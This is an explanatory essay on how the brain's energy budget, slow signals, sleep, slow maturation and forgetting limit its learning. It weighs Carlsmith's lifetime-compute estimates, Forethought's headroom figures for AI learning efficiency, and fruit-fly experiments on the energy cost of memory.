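# What the brain's energy budget, slow signals, sleep, slow maturation and forgetting cost it as a learner, and what machines could gain without them

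## How can the cost of the brain's limits be measured?

The human brain learns under physical limits that computers share only in part or not at all. It runs on 10 to 20 watts, and its cells signal slowly and not very reliably. People sleep for about a third of their lives, take about two decades to grow up, and forget much of what they learn. Some forecasters of AI progress, including the research organisation Forethought, count limits like these among the reasons why learning software could become far more efficient than a brain. To judge that claim, we need a measure of how well something learns and a way to tell a physical constraint (a limit set by the brain's material, energy supply or growth) from a useful part of the brain's method of learning.

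### How brains and artificial networks learn

The brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that send and receive signals. A neuron collects signals from other neurons, and when its voltage crosses a threshold it fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, the connections to other neurons, where the spike can release chemicals that cross a tiny gap and make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of a synapse is how much one spike affects the next neuron, and it changes with experience. Many neuroscientists treat this change, called synaptic plasticity, as the main way a brain stores what it has learned. The changes can fade within seconds or last.

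The rule that governs the changes is still unsettled. In the simplest models, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it joins, and perhaps also on a reward signal. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and found no consensus model of how the brain learns.

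Artificial neural networks borrow the outline. Their units add up weighted inputs and pass the sum through a simple function. The weights are the network's parameters, and each corresponds roughly to the strength of a synapse. In the usual method of training, a computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter a little. Then it does the same with the next example. The backward step costs about as much as the forward one, so a single lesson is cheap. The number of lessons is what makes training expensive. Carlsmith gives the case of ResNet-152, a network that recognises images: it needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and needed about 1e19 to train, a billion times more. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single sum or multiplication, and 1e10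 means a 1 followed by ten zeros.)

### Four things a better learner can save

One learner can improve on another by reaching the same ability with less data, less computation, less elapsed time or less energy. Needing less data is called sample efficiency, and needing less computation is called compute efficiency. People often conflate the two as "efficiency", but a learner can have either without the other.

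Suppose a network learns to recognise birds from a million photographs, each shown once. A second network reaches the same accuracy from a tenth as many photographs, each shown twenty times. The table gives invented figures for the second network on different hardware.

| Set-up | Photographs | Looks (computation) | Elapsed time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, one chip | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 hours | 3 kWh |
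| Second network, one chip | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 20 hours | 6 kWh |
| Second network, ten chips | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 2 hours | 6 kWh |
| Second network, one slow, frugal chip | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 40 hours | 0.6 kWh |

Saving one resource doesn't necessarily save another. The second network needs a tenth as much data as the first but twice as much computation. Running ten chips in parallel saves time but not energy, and the energy-saving chip takes longer.

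Comparisons between people and machines need the same care. AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go from about 5 million games. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play roughly 180,000. The gap in data is more than one order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten), but we can't infer the gaps in the other three columns from it.

A claim that some limit "makes the brain inefficient" is incomplete unless it specifies which resource the brain uses inefficiently. Resources also differ in their value to a developer. Developers can buy electricity and chips, but for some skills the relevant experience is scarce at any price.

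### Lifetime learning compute

For computation there is a common yardstick, lifetime learning compute: the computation that a human brain performs while growing up and learning. The usual figure comes from one multiplication. Take 1e15 FLOP per second as the brain's rate and a billion seconds as the learning period, and the product is

1e15 FLOP per second × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP.

A billion seconds is almost 32 years. Counting only up to age eighteen would reduce the total by a little under half, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about the rate.

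The rate of 1e15 FLOP per second is Carlsmith's central estimate, which he reaches mainly by counting the spikes that arrive at synapses. A brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, and each receives a spike between once a second and once every ten seconds, which makes 1e13 to 1e15 arrivals per second. To imitate one arrival, he allows between 1 FLOP, for a single addition to the receiving neuron's voltage, and 100 FLOP, which covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for the way a spike's effect rises and fades. This gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second. A separate count, of the arithmetic needed to decide whether each neuron fires, falls in the same range.

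The computation used for learning has to be estimated separately, and it is the part that matters most here. Carlsmith's best guess is that changes at synapses take no more computation than the signals themselves, up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, partly because many of the processes are slow. He also ranks this among the largest uncertainties in the calculation.

His overall judgement is that 1e15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the job requires more than 1e21. Multiplied by a billion seconds, his figures for the rate give these lifetime totals:

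| Rate (FLOP per second) | Where the rate stands in Carlsmith's estimate | Lifetime total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | low end of the main range | 1e22 |
| 1e15 | more likely than not enough | 1e24 |
| 1e17 | high end of the main range | 1e26 |
| 1e21 | under 10% chance that more is required | 1e30 |

The main range alone spans four orders of magnitude, and there are serious arguments for estimates both above and below it. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer artificial network to predict the output of one very detailed simulated neuron. If every neuron required such a network, the brain's rate would be about 2e21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith considers the result interesting but weak evidence, because it was a single unpublished study when he wrote and a smaller network might have done as well.

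Carlsmith also applies his method to a computer chip to show how it could overestimate capacity. Someone who did not understand the chip might multiply its number of transistors by its clock speed and arrive at 2e19 operations per second. The chip actually delivers about 1e14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overstate the brain's capacity in the same way. On balance, Carlsmith finds the case for lower numbers stronger, though he warns that the experts he spoke to may have favored them from the start.

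"Enough" in his conclusion means sufficient, but not necessarily the minimum. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary of the work, compares the problem to building a bridge when only one other bridge exists to learn from. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many are sufficient, but not how few a better engineer could use. Similarly, 1e24 FLOP describes one learner that works, and doesn't set a lower limit for learners in general. The figure also leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the newborn brain.

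Lifetime learning compute is therefore poorly suited to fine comparisons. A machine that needed 1e27 FLOP to reach human ability would be 1,000 times less compute-efficient than a person under the central estimate, but anywhere from 10 to 100,000 times less efficient across the main range.

The loss from a single limit is easier to measure because it is a ratio. If a limit wastes half of a brain's learning computation, removing it halves the computation needed, whether the lifetime total is 1e22 or 1e26. Measuring the ratio requires knowing how well the same learner would do without the limit.

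### Telling a constraint from a part of the method

Imagining the brain without one of its limits is hard, because a feature that looks like a defect may be useful. For example, when a spike arrives at a synapse, the chance that a given release site lets out its chemicals is below 10% in some synapses and above 90% in others. This unreliability may not be a defect, since the brain can build reliable synapses by giving them more release sites, and some researchers think that noise brings benefits. Carlsmith guesses that the unreliability has a lot to do with saving resources, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter, whom he consulted, pointed out that the energy explanation is unproven.

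Medical ethics offers a method for sorting such cases. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask when it is sensible to try to improve on the human body with drugs or other interventions. Evolution has produced organs far more intricate than anything people can build, and even ordinary medicine often does harm, so there is some reason to leave a healthy body alone. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore ask of every proposed change why, if it would be an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer.

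- **Changed tradeoffs.** The trait was a good compromise in the conditions in which humans evolved, and conditions have changed since. Something that used to be scarce is now plentiful, or life makes different demands.
- **Value discordance.** Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants, and people want other things as well. A brain that was superb at mathematics and left no children would count as a failure in evolutionary terms.
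- **Evolutionary restrictions.** The trait would have been useful all along, but evolution had no path to it, while engineers have tools and materials that open one.

Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with the last answer, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what modern technology cannot. Brains still offer some decent candidates. Carlsmith lists several restrictions that constrain human designers much less: a brain has to grow from the inside, it cannot be redesigned from scratch, and its plan has to fit into a genome of about a gigabyte at most, far too little to specify 1e14 connections one by one.

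The brain's use of energy is Bostrom and Sandberg's most fully developed example of a changed tradeoff. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. In newborns the share is 60%, which puts the child in competition with its mother for food. When food was often scarce, extra calories for thinking had to be taken from other uses, so a brain that needed more energy could easily have done more harm than good. Bostrom and Sandberg also point out that bats that hunt in open spaces, where mental demands are low and nutritional demands are high, have relatively small brains. Most people in rich countries now have more food than they need. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore give a "green light" to a change that would provide more mental energy in exchange for more calories, because there is a convincing explanation for why it did not evolve and that explanation no longer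 applies.

The same conclusion can't be drawn about sleep, because sleep has functions besides saving energy, and scientists understand them poorly. If saving energy were its only function, the same argument would apply, and a drug that kept people awake would have almost no downside. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, explains the need for caution: without knowing what trade-off lies behind a trait, nobody can tell whether that trade-off has changed. It compares this rule to G. K. Chesterton's advice to find out what a fence across a road is for before taking it down.

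This argument was about people. For a machine, there are no side effects on the rest of a body to consider, and far more of the tradeoffs have changed. The birth canal does not limit a data centre's size, for example, and a data centre does not have to survive winter food shortages. The case for removing the energy limit therefore looks even stronger for machines than for people.

Explanations of why a trait evolved are easy to invent and hard to check. Even a correct one shows only that a limit had some reason to exist apart from learning, which makes it a plausible constraint, and not how much the limit hinders learning. The brain's way of learning may have adapted to scarcity so thoroughly that extra energy would go unused, or a trait that arose to save calories may since have become useful for learning too.

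### Testing a limit directly

Experiments can test what the evolutionary argument only makes plausible. In one kind, a researcher trains two copies of a network on the same task, imposes the limit on one of them, and records how much data, computation, time and energy each copy needs to reach the same score. If the limited copy does worse, the comparison shows which resources it needs more of because of the limit. If it does better, the supposed defect is a useful part of the learning method, and removing it would make learning worse.

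Kaplanis and colleagues ran an experiment close to this in 2018, which Carlsmith describes. In real synapses, the strength of each connection depends on complex molecular machinery, some of which changes quickly and some slowly. The researchers gave a simplified version of this machinery, with 30 extra variables per synapse, to artificial agents that learned by reward. The added complexity reduced catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network trains on new ones. It also made the agents take 1.5 to 2 times as long to run, though Carlsmith is unsure about the details of that figure. The experiment doesn't prove that brains benefit in the same way, because the agents used only a theoretical model of a synapse.

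That gap affects all tests on machines. A limit may hurt an artificial network because the network has no defence against it. Brains seem to cope with unreliable neurons by spreading the same information across many of them, so noise that ruins a small network might do a brain little harm, although the brain needs extra neurons to protect itself this way.

The other kind of test relaxes the limit in a living creature, which has the advantage of using a real brain. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a modest example in people: demanding mental work lowers blood sugar by about 5% within 15 minutes, and studies have found that raising blood sugar improves performance on demanding tasks. Taken at face value, the result suggests that a shortage of fuel can limit thinking for short periods. It is weak evidence about learning over years, and extra sugar adds fuel without changing the brain itself. Experiments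 on animals can go further, but Carlsmith notes that researchers can mostly give rats only very simple tasks and that results in animals may not carry over to humans.

In both kinds of test, removing one limit may not improve learning if another still holds it back. Similarly, a faster processor does little for a computer if data don't reach it any sooner. A brain with faster neurons but unchanged connections between them might learn no faster, and an experimenter who changed only the neurons would wrongly conclude that their speed doesn't matter. Because the limits interact, multiplying the gains from separate experiments can greatly overestimate or underestimate the gain from removing all the limits.

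## How much do published estimates expect from removing the brain's physical constraints?

Forethought has published two estimates of how far learning software could surpass a human brain. Both combine several gains, only one of which comes from removing physical constraints. Forethought guesses that this gain is a factor of 3 to 100, or 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude, compared with 4 to 14 orders of magnitude for all the gains multiplied together.

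### The two estimates

Both estimates measure headroom, the improvement in learning efficiency still possible before software reaches its effective limits. At those limits, no program could get more ability out of the same hardware. With one order of magnitude (OOM) of headroom, better software could make a computer as useful for training as one ten times as powerful running the old software.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (February 2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated that AI training could become about 13 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more efficient. They started from GPT-6, which did not yet exist, and projected that training it would take 1e29 FLOP, 100,000 times a person's lifetime learning compute of 1e24 FLOP. If one FLOP did as much useful work in the machine as in the brain, the machine would be 5 OOMs less efficient than a person.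 They then added 4 to 12 OOMs for improvements on the brain itself, giving a total of 9 to 17, with 13 as the midpoint. They called the work a rough research note and warned that they had limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

The estimate of 4 to 12 OOMs came from Davidson's unfinished draft of Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In the version published in August, Forethought narrowed the range to 4 to 10 OOMs and changed the starting point to an AI system that could replace every human researcher at an AI company. Forethought assumed that training this system would take 1e28 FLOP, 4 OOMs more than a person needs, but gave a range of 2 to 6 OOMs for the gap because both the training figure and the brain's computation are uncertain.

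| Estimate | OOMs to reach human learning | OOMs beyond human learning | Total | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 5 | 4 to 12 | 9 to 17 | 13 |
| August 2025 | 2 to 6 | 4 to 10 | 6 to 16 | 11 |

The relevant figures are those for learning beyond the human level, because the gap between machines and people is not evidence about the brain's limits. Both figures come from Davidson's work, so their agreement is not independent support.

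### Seven gains multiplied together

The August figure for improvements on the brain combines seven gains. The first three in the table concern the data that people learn from.

| Source of gain | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| No biological physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
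| The best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven multiplied | about 7,000 to 9e13 | 4 to 14 |

"Better material" is the gain from replacing ordinary experience with lessons carefully prepared by an outstanding teacher, or with demonstrations by a superhuman AI. "Human variation" is the gain that would come from combining all the mutations that make some people cleverer than others. The case for a better algorithm is that evolution searches blindly and has to fit its algorithm into the genome. "Coordination" is the gain if copies of an AI could pass each other their internal signals directly, whereas people have to use language.

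Forethought considered 14 orders of magnitude extremely high and suspected that it had counted some gains twice, so it cut the top of the range to 10. That cut is a factor of 10,000, whereas Forethought allows at most a factor of 100 for physical constraints. For example, Forethought lists the rule by which synapses change as a physical constraint, but the rule is also part of the brain's learning algorithm, so the gain from replacing it could be counted under both. The total also reaches 14 only if all seven guesses are at their maximum.

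In Forethought's estimate, physical constraints contribute about an eighth of the OOMs at the bottom of the range and a seventh at the top. If removing them gained nothing, the other six items would still give 3.5 to 12 OOMs combined. Someone could therefore reject the idea that biology holds back learning and still accept most of the estimated headroom.

### Which limits the figure covers

The range of 3 to 100 covers three constraints. Signals have to cross the distance between parts of the brain, and they travel slowly. The brain can't share weights, that is, use the same parameters in several parts of a network, as transformers (the networks behind modern language models) do. And a synapse changes only in response to what happens near it, whereas the usual training method for artificial networks adjusts every parameter according to its effect on the final error.

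Forethought counts these constraints because they restrict which learning algorithms a brain can run. Faster signals would save a machine time directly, but they would save computation only if they made a better algorithm possible.

Forethought also gives reasons why the gain might be smaller than it looks. Computers have constraints too, such as in how they access memory. Evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, while researchers who improve only software must use existing chips. Forethought doesn't show how it calculated the range of 3 to 100 from these considerations, and admits that the size of the effect is hard to know. Davidson has explained that he asked people with relevant expertise to guess the gains that have no transparent calculation.

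The item doesn't cover energy, sleep, slow maturation, forgetting or the unreliability of the brain's signals. The estimate does include sleep and the length of a human life elsewhere.

| Limit | Where it enters the August estimate |
|---|---|
| Slow signals | Physical constraints |
| Local changes at synapses | Physical constraints |
| Sleep | More time on relevant material |
| Short life | Enough data for the brain's size |
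| Energy, noisy signals, slow maturation, forgetting | Nowhere by name |

Sleep accounts for little of the expected gain. Forethought reasons that people do at most 8 hours of focused learning a day and a machine could do 24, which gives its lower figure of 3 for time on relevant material. But a machine would have only 1.5 times as many hours as someone who studied through all 16 waking hours, so sleep alone accounts for less than 0.2 OOMs, even assuming that a sleeping brain learns nothing.

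### The gain from a longer education

A short life matters much more. The largest estimated gain in the list, a factor of up to 100,000, rests on the idea that the brain has far too many synapses for the amount it experiences. Forethought considers it very plausible that biology causes this mismatch, because no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years.

The calculation borrows a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. DeepMind researchers fitted this one, known as the Chinchilla law, to language models in 2022. It has the form

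error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of data points and the other letters are constants. E is the error that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the network gets bigger, and the third shrinks as it sees more data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget can afford a bigger network only by showing it less data. The best compromise is roughly 20 data points for each parameter.

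Forethought treats the brain as a network with 1e14 parameters, one for each synapse, that receives one data point per second for thirty years, or 1e9 in all. The formula for training compute then gives 6e23 FLOP, close to the usual figure for lifetime learning compute. But at 20 data points per parameter, a network of this size should be trained on 2e15 data points, which would take more than 60 million years at one per second.

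If the brain obeyed this law, almost all of its avoidable error would come from the shortage of data, and most of its synapses would do little to reduce that error. A much smaller network could reach the same error with far less computation. Tamay Besiroglu wrote code for Forethought to calculate the saving and found that it was 4.5 orders of magnitude.

That saving in computation requires more data, because a smaller network makes more errors and needs more examples than the brain did to compensate. A machine can process those examples quickly, but somebody still has to supply them. For skills where experience is scarce, the largest gain in Forethought's list may be out of reach.

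Nobody knows whether the brain obeys a law of this kind. Forethought accepts that the best balance for a brain could be completely different and allows for a gain as small as 10. The result also depends on counting one data point per second. Eyes and ears deliver far more detail, and a higher count would make the brain look less short of data.

### More ability from the same computation

A gain of 100, as Forethought uses the term, means that a machine given the same 1e24 FLOP as a person could reach a level of ability for which a learner like the brain would need 1e26. It doesn't mean that the machine could learn everything a person learns with a hundredth of the computation, 1e22 FLOP.

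Forethought thinks that savings at a fixed level of ability could run out much sooner, because every ability needs some minimum of computation. It gives the example of a single forward pass of GPT-4, the computation for one step of its output. No software could train a human-level AI with so little. (Besiroglu's 4.5 OOMs are a saving at a fixed level of performance, so they fit awkwardly into a total that Forethought reads the other way.)

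Doubling the computation in human lifetime learning corresponds to about 30 IQ points, according to a rough estimate from the same paper. A factor of 3 is 1.6 doublings and a factor of 100 is 6.6, so removing the physical constraints would add between about 50 and 200 points. The upper figure shouldn't be taken literally, because IQ ranks people against each other and nobody has ever scored that far above average.

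Forethought's forecast converts headroom into years of progress at the recent pace. The effective computation behind AI training has recently grown about tenfold each year, so each order of magnitude of headroom counts as one year. By this conversion, removing the brain's physical constraints is worth between six months and two years of progress.

### Doubts and objections

Forethought says its figures for the distance to effective limits are massively uncertain and involve a fair amount of guesswork. Gains of this size would also be much larger than any on record. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 rose by two orders of magnitude in three years, and found no examples of much bigger gains over any period. But Forethought thinks the gain from removing physical constraints could plausibly exceed its upper figure.

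A fixed number of orders of magnitude may also be the wrong kind of answer. Some new algorithms are better because the computation they need grows more slowly as problems get bigger, so their advantage over the old algorithm depends on the size of the problem. Any single figure for that advantage is an average over the problems the estimator had in mind.

Another objection is that evolution has already optimised the most important learning. On this view, children spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a basic model of the world, and evolution has heavily optimised at least the first couple of years of this, so better schooling would make little difference to the total learning a person needs. Davidson conceded that 13 orders of magnitude sounds like a lot, but said that when he and his colleagues added up the possible improvements on the brain, they could easily get more than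 8. He asked whether the critic would still accept that learning from the age of five or six could become orders of magnitude more efficient, and pointed out that the objection doesn't address the shortage of data relative to synapses. The critic agreed that learning at around age ten is probably far from an evolutionary optimum.

The objection's strength depends on what the OOMs measure. Suppose that learning takes thirty years and that nothing can improve on the first two. Even if the other 28 years required no computation, the total would fall by only a factor of 15, or 1.2 OOMs. This would refute a claim that machines could reach human ability with 4 to 10 OOMs less computation. It weakens Forethought's actual claim much less, because a machine that used two years' worth of computation on the basics would have 28 years' worth left to use better than people do. Evolution also optimised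 infancy for a brain with slow signals and local synapses, so even if its solution is the best available to a baby, a machine may have a better one.

Other sceptics doubt the total. Erdil and Barnett (2025), whom Forethought cites, doubt that AI systems could sustain explosive improvement in their own software for more than one order of magnitude. Their figure covers all software progress, so we can't infer from it what share would come from removing the brain's constraints. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that forecasts of AI becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent within days or hours neglect the physics and engineering of computation.

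Headroom is also different from progress, since researchers may never get near the limit. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI, estimates how much software improves when research effort doubles. Their central estimates from counts of published papers suggest that software more than doubles, in which case AI systems that did the research could speed up their own improvement. But the uncertainty is wide, and if computation for experiments stays fixed, a simple correction cuts all their estimates to about a third of their size, below the level needed for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill blame the disagreement among experts on poor data and poorly fitting models, and they recommend experiments, for instance to measure how much of past software progress came from better training data. The range of 3 to 100 for physical constraints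 has no data behind it, so their complaint applies to it even more strongly.

### The gap in data

Forethought's estimate of headroom concerns computation, but people learn from far less data than machines do. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), language models learn from about 5 to 6 orders of magnitude more tokens (words or pieces of words) than a person processes in a lifetime. The brain's biological limits therefore don't prevent it from learning from very little data, and some of them may even help.

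The brain's size explains only a little of its lead in data efficiency. In the Chinchilla formula, making a network bigger reduces the error due to its limited size, so it can reach the same total error with less data. But even an infinitely large network would still need about a tenth as much data as one whose size and data are well balanced. If the formula holds, at least 4 of the 5 to 6 orders of magnitude must come from something else, such as a better learning algorithm, better data or what evolution built into the newborn brain.

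Some writers think comparisons like this exaggerate the difference. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a teenager who learns to drive in about thirty hours has already had years of other experience, so those hours are only the last stage of training. This is a good reply to comparisons of single skills, but it doesn't close the gap of 5 to 6 orders of magnitude, because that figure already counts everything a person processes in a lifetime.

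Forethought still expects AI to learn from as little data as people do, or less, once AI systems have taken over AI research and made many years of progress in one. Its main reason is that people show that such learning is possible. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* attributes the same argument to Davidson, who thinks the breakthrough will probably come quickly.

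Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will reach that point, because nobody has established how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved so far. It is more hopeful about in-context learning, where a model learns a skill from material in its context window while its parameters stay fixed. This already takes much less data than training, though it is less flexible than human learning and works over shorter periods. Forethought expects it to improve if models can store what they learn as internal "thoughts" instead of words.

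Models could also generate their own practice material from a small amount of real experience. Like the second bird-recognising network, they would use more computation and less real-world data. If all these approaches fail, Forethought expects AI systems to search for an entirely new method of learning.

According to one of the article's footnotes, no person has ten years' experience with a technique invented last month, but thousands of copies of an AI could read everything about it and practise it in parallel. This would save time but not necessarily data, since each copy would use its own experience.

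The human example proves that a learner can match human sample efficiency, but it doesn't support the other half of Forethought's prediction, that machines can beat it. Removing the brain's physical constraints would help machines beat it only if those constraints make people need more data. Forethought's factor of 3 to 100 is an estimate of computation, not of data.

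## How much of the brain's energy does learning use?

Forethought's list of physical constraints leaves out energy, the limit with the clearest evolutionary explanation. A shortage of energy could hold back learning by restricting either the signals that carry experience through the brain or the changes at synapses that store it. Neuroscientists know fairly well how much energy signalling uses. They are much less certain how much storage uses, and the published estimates seem at first to contradict each other.

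### Where the 20 watts go

Neurons use 75–80% of the brain's energy, and glial cells, which support them, use the rest. Neurons use much of their share to move ions (charged atoms). A neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane by holding sodium ions outside and potassium ions inside. Every signal lets some ions through, and molecular pumps then push them back. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel.

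David Attwell and Simon Laughlin published an energy budget for these signals in 2001. *Postsynaptic Potential Energy as Determinant of Synaptic Plasticity* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives more recent energy shares from two 2012 papers, one by Harris, Jolivet and Attwell and the other by Howarth and colleagues. The last column converts the shares to watts, assuming they hold for a human brain that uses 20 watts.

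| Use | Share of neurons' energy | Watts |
|---|---|---|
| Housekeeping | 25% | 3.9 |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 15% | 2.3 |
| Firing spikes | 16% | 2.5 |
| Synaptic transmission | 44% | 6.8 |
| Glial cells | not included | 4.5 |

The brain's energy budget does not list learning separately. Its largest item is synaptic transmission, the passing of signals from one neuron to the next. It also includes housekeeping, the upkeep that any cell needs.

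The brain's total energy use hardly changes with what it is doing. Karbowski (2019), in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory*, cites imaging experiments in which stimulation raised energy use by only about 10% above its resting level. An hour of hard study therefore can't use much more energy than an hour of idleness. But some of the resting energy may go toward storing and preserving memories.

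### The cost of changing a synapse

Karbowski used molecular data from rat brains to estimate how much ATP a synapse uses when its strength is changing. The synapse uses ATP to pump out the calcium that flowed in and triggered the change, rebuild its internal skeleton of the protein actin, and replace worn-out proteins. Phosphorylation, which activates a protein by attaching a phosphate group to it, uses by far the most ATP. Each attachment uses one ATP molecule.

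| Process | ATP molecules per minute in one synapse |
|---|---|
| Phosphorylation | 310,000 to 910,000 |
| Rebuilding the actin skeleton | 8,100 |
| Pumping out calcium | 6,000 |
| Replacing proteins | 3,700 |
| Recycling the chemical that triggers plasticity | 1,600 |
| Fast transmission, for comparison | 8,400,000 |

Karbowski concludes that plasticity typically uses 4.0% to 11.2% as much energy as fast excitatory transmission, the ordinary signalling at these synapses. If the same ratio held for all synaptic transmission in the human brain, which uses 6.8 watts, plasticity would use 0.3 to 0.8 watts, or 1% to 4% of the brain's energy.

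Nearly all of this estimate depends on phosphorylation. Karbowski assumed that plasticity speeds up phosphorylation in a tenth of the proteins at the synapse, and he took the faster rate from a single protein because there are almost no measurements for the others. If every protein went through the phosphorylation cycle at the maximum rate, plasticity would use nearly twice as much energy as transmission.

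The estimate also includes the energy synapses use to preserve what they already store. They need this energy because their molecules constantly move and break down. In most versions of Karbowski's mathematical model, storing a new memory increases this energy use by only a small fraction.

### What a memory costs a fruit fly

Experiments on fruit flies suggest that memory uses much more energy. They concern consolidation, which turns a fragile new memory into a lasting one. Consolidated memory takes two forms in flies. Long-term memory requires new proteins, and when flies learn to avoid something, it forms only after several lessons with rests in between. Anaesthesia-resistant memory requires no new proteins, forms after a single lesson or several in quick succession, and fades within days.

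Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, trained flies to associate a smell with a mechanical shock, then exposed them to extreme stress without food. Flies that had formed long-term memories died sooner than untrained flies. Girard, Jiang and van Rossum (2023), in *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation*, estimated that long-term memory shortened survival by about 4.5 hours, or roughly 20%, after allowing for the effects of the smell and the shock alone. Anaesthesia-resistant memory had no detectable effect on survival.

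If long-term memory uses so much energy, a starving fly would do better without it. In *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory* (2013), Plaçais and Preat tested whether starving flies stop forming it. They kept flies without food for 21 hours and then gave them spaced lessons that paired a smell with electric shocks. The starved flies still remembered the smell a day later, so Plaçais and Preat used drugs to find out which kind of memory they had formed. A drug that blocks protein production impaired the memory of fed flies but not of starved ones. A drug that disrupts anaesthesia-resistant memory did the reverse. The starved flies had formed anaesthesia-resistant memory, which takes less energy, instead of long-term memory. When they were fed sugar just before training, they formed long-term memory again.

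The switch depends on two pairs of neurons that release dopamine. In fed flies, the activity of these neurons rises and falls slowly during the rests between lessons, which allows long-term memory to form. Starvation suppresses this rhythm. Plaçais and Preat bred flies with a heat-sensitive channel in these neurons, then activated the neurons with a minute of warm air after each of five lessons. Starved flies treated this way formed long-term memories again. Without food or water, they also died about 30% sooner than flies that had the same lessons and warm air but carried an additional gene that kept the channel out of these neurons.

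Two controls link the early deaths to the memory. Activating the neurons didn't shorten survival in flies that had no training, and it made no significant difference in flies that received the smells and shocks separately and so had nothing to associate.

Hunger suppresses only some long-term memories. A starved fly that finds sugar with a smell still forms a long-term memory of the smell after a single lesson, and Plaçais and Preat suggest that the meal provides more energy than forming the memory uses. Mammals may also save energy by limiting long-term memory when energy is short. Girard and colleagues cite evidence that an energy shortage blocks the lasting kind of synaptic strengthening in mammals but not the temporary kind.

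These results are good evidence that energy can limit learning in an animal close to starvation. The fed flies formed long-term memories without help, so the results give no reason to think a well-fed animal would learn better with more food.

### Ten millijoules per bit

Girard and colleagues converted the lost hours into energy. A fly that isn't starving uses about 7 microwatts, so 4.5 hours of life correspond to

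7e-6 watts × 16,200 seconds ≈ 0.11 joules,

or 110 millijoules (mJ), with an error of 100 mJ either way. They also made a second estimate from sugar, because flies eat about twice as much as usual just after training. The extra sugar contains about 42 mJ, and perhaps 20 mJ of that reaches the cells as ATP. But the standard deviation of the measured intake is 160 mJ, nearly four times the average.

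Girard and colleagues estimate that learning one lesson takes the fly roughly 100 mJ. The fly has to store at least one bit, whether to avoid the smell, but they allow about ten bits in case it stores more detail, such as how bad the shock was. At ten bits, the estimate is 10 mJ per bit.

Both measurements could be misleading. Mery and Kawecki describe the stress in their experiment as desiccation, and a fly that dies of thirst may still have energy left. The sugar measurement assumes that flies eat more because they have used more energy. Francés, Comyn and colleagues found in *Aversive learning hijacks a brain sugar sensor to consolidate memory* (2026) that spaced lessons put sugar-sensing neurons in the brains of well-fed flies into a state normally associated with fasting. Their institute, ESPCI Paris, describes this in *When learning makes the Brain Hungry* (2026) as a kind of hunger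 that doesn't reflect the body's reserves. Some of the extra eating may therefore be a response to this false hunger.

Taken at face value, 10 mJ per bit is about 20 million times the energy a solid-state drive uses to write a bit, which is about 0.5 nanojoules. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the drive only records a bit it receives, while the fly has to extract the bit from experience.

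### How both estimates can hold

The flies' energy use also far exceeds what Karbowski's molecular figures can explain. Girard and colleagues calculate from his work that an hour of increased phosphorylation uses about 9 picojoules per synapse. A thousand synapses would then use 9 nanojoules, compared with 100 millijoules for the whole fly. Girard and colleagues describe this gap as three orders of magnitude, but by their own figures it is seven.

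The evidence also seems to conflict over which of the two kinds of memory uses more energy. In flies, it is the long-term kind, which needs new proteins. Yet protein replacement is a minor item in Karbowski's list. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* (Karbowski, 2021) adds a rough estimate that the late, consolidating phase of plasticity uses much less energy than the early phase.

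Both accounts can still be right if very little of the flies' energy goes to the synaptic changes that store the memory. Forming a long-term memory may require replay, the reactivation of past experience, which would use energy for signalling across much of the brain. The training may also change the fly's behaviour or body in ways that use energy, and Girard and colleagues doubt that the original controls fully excluded this.

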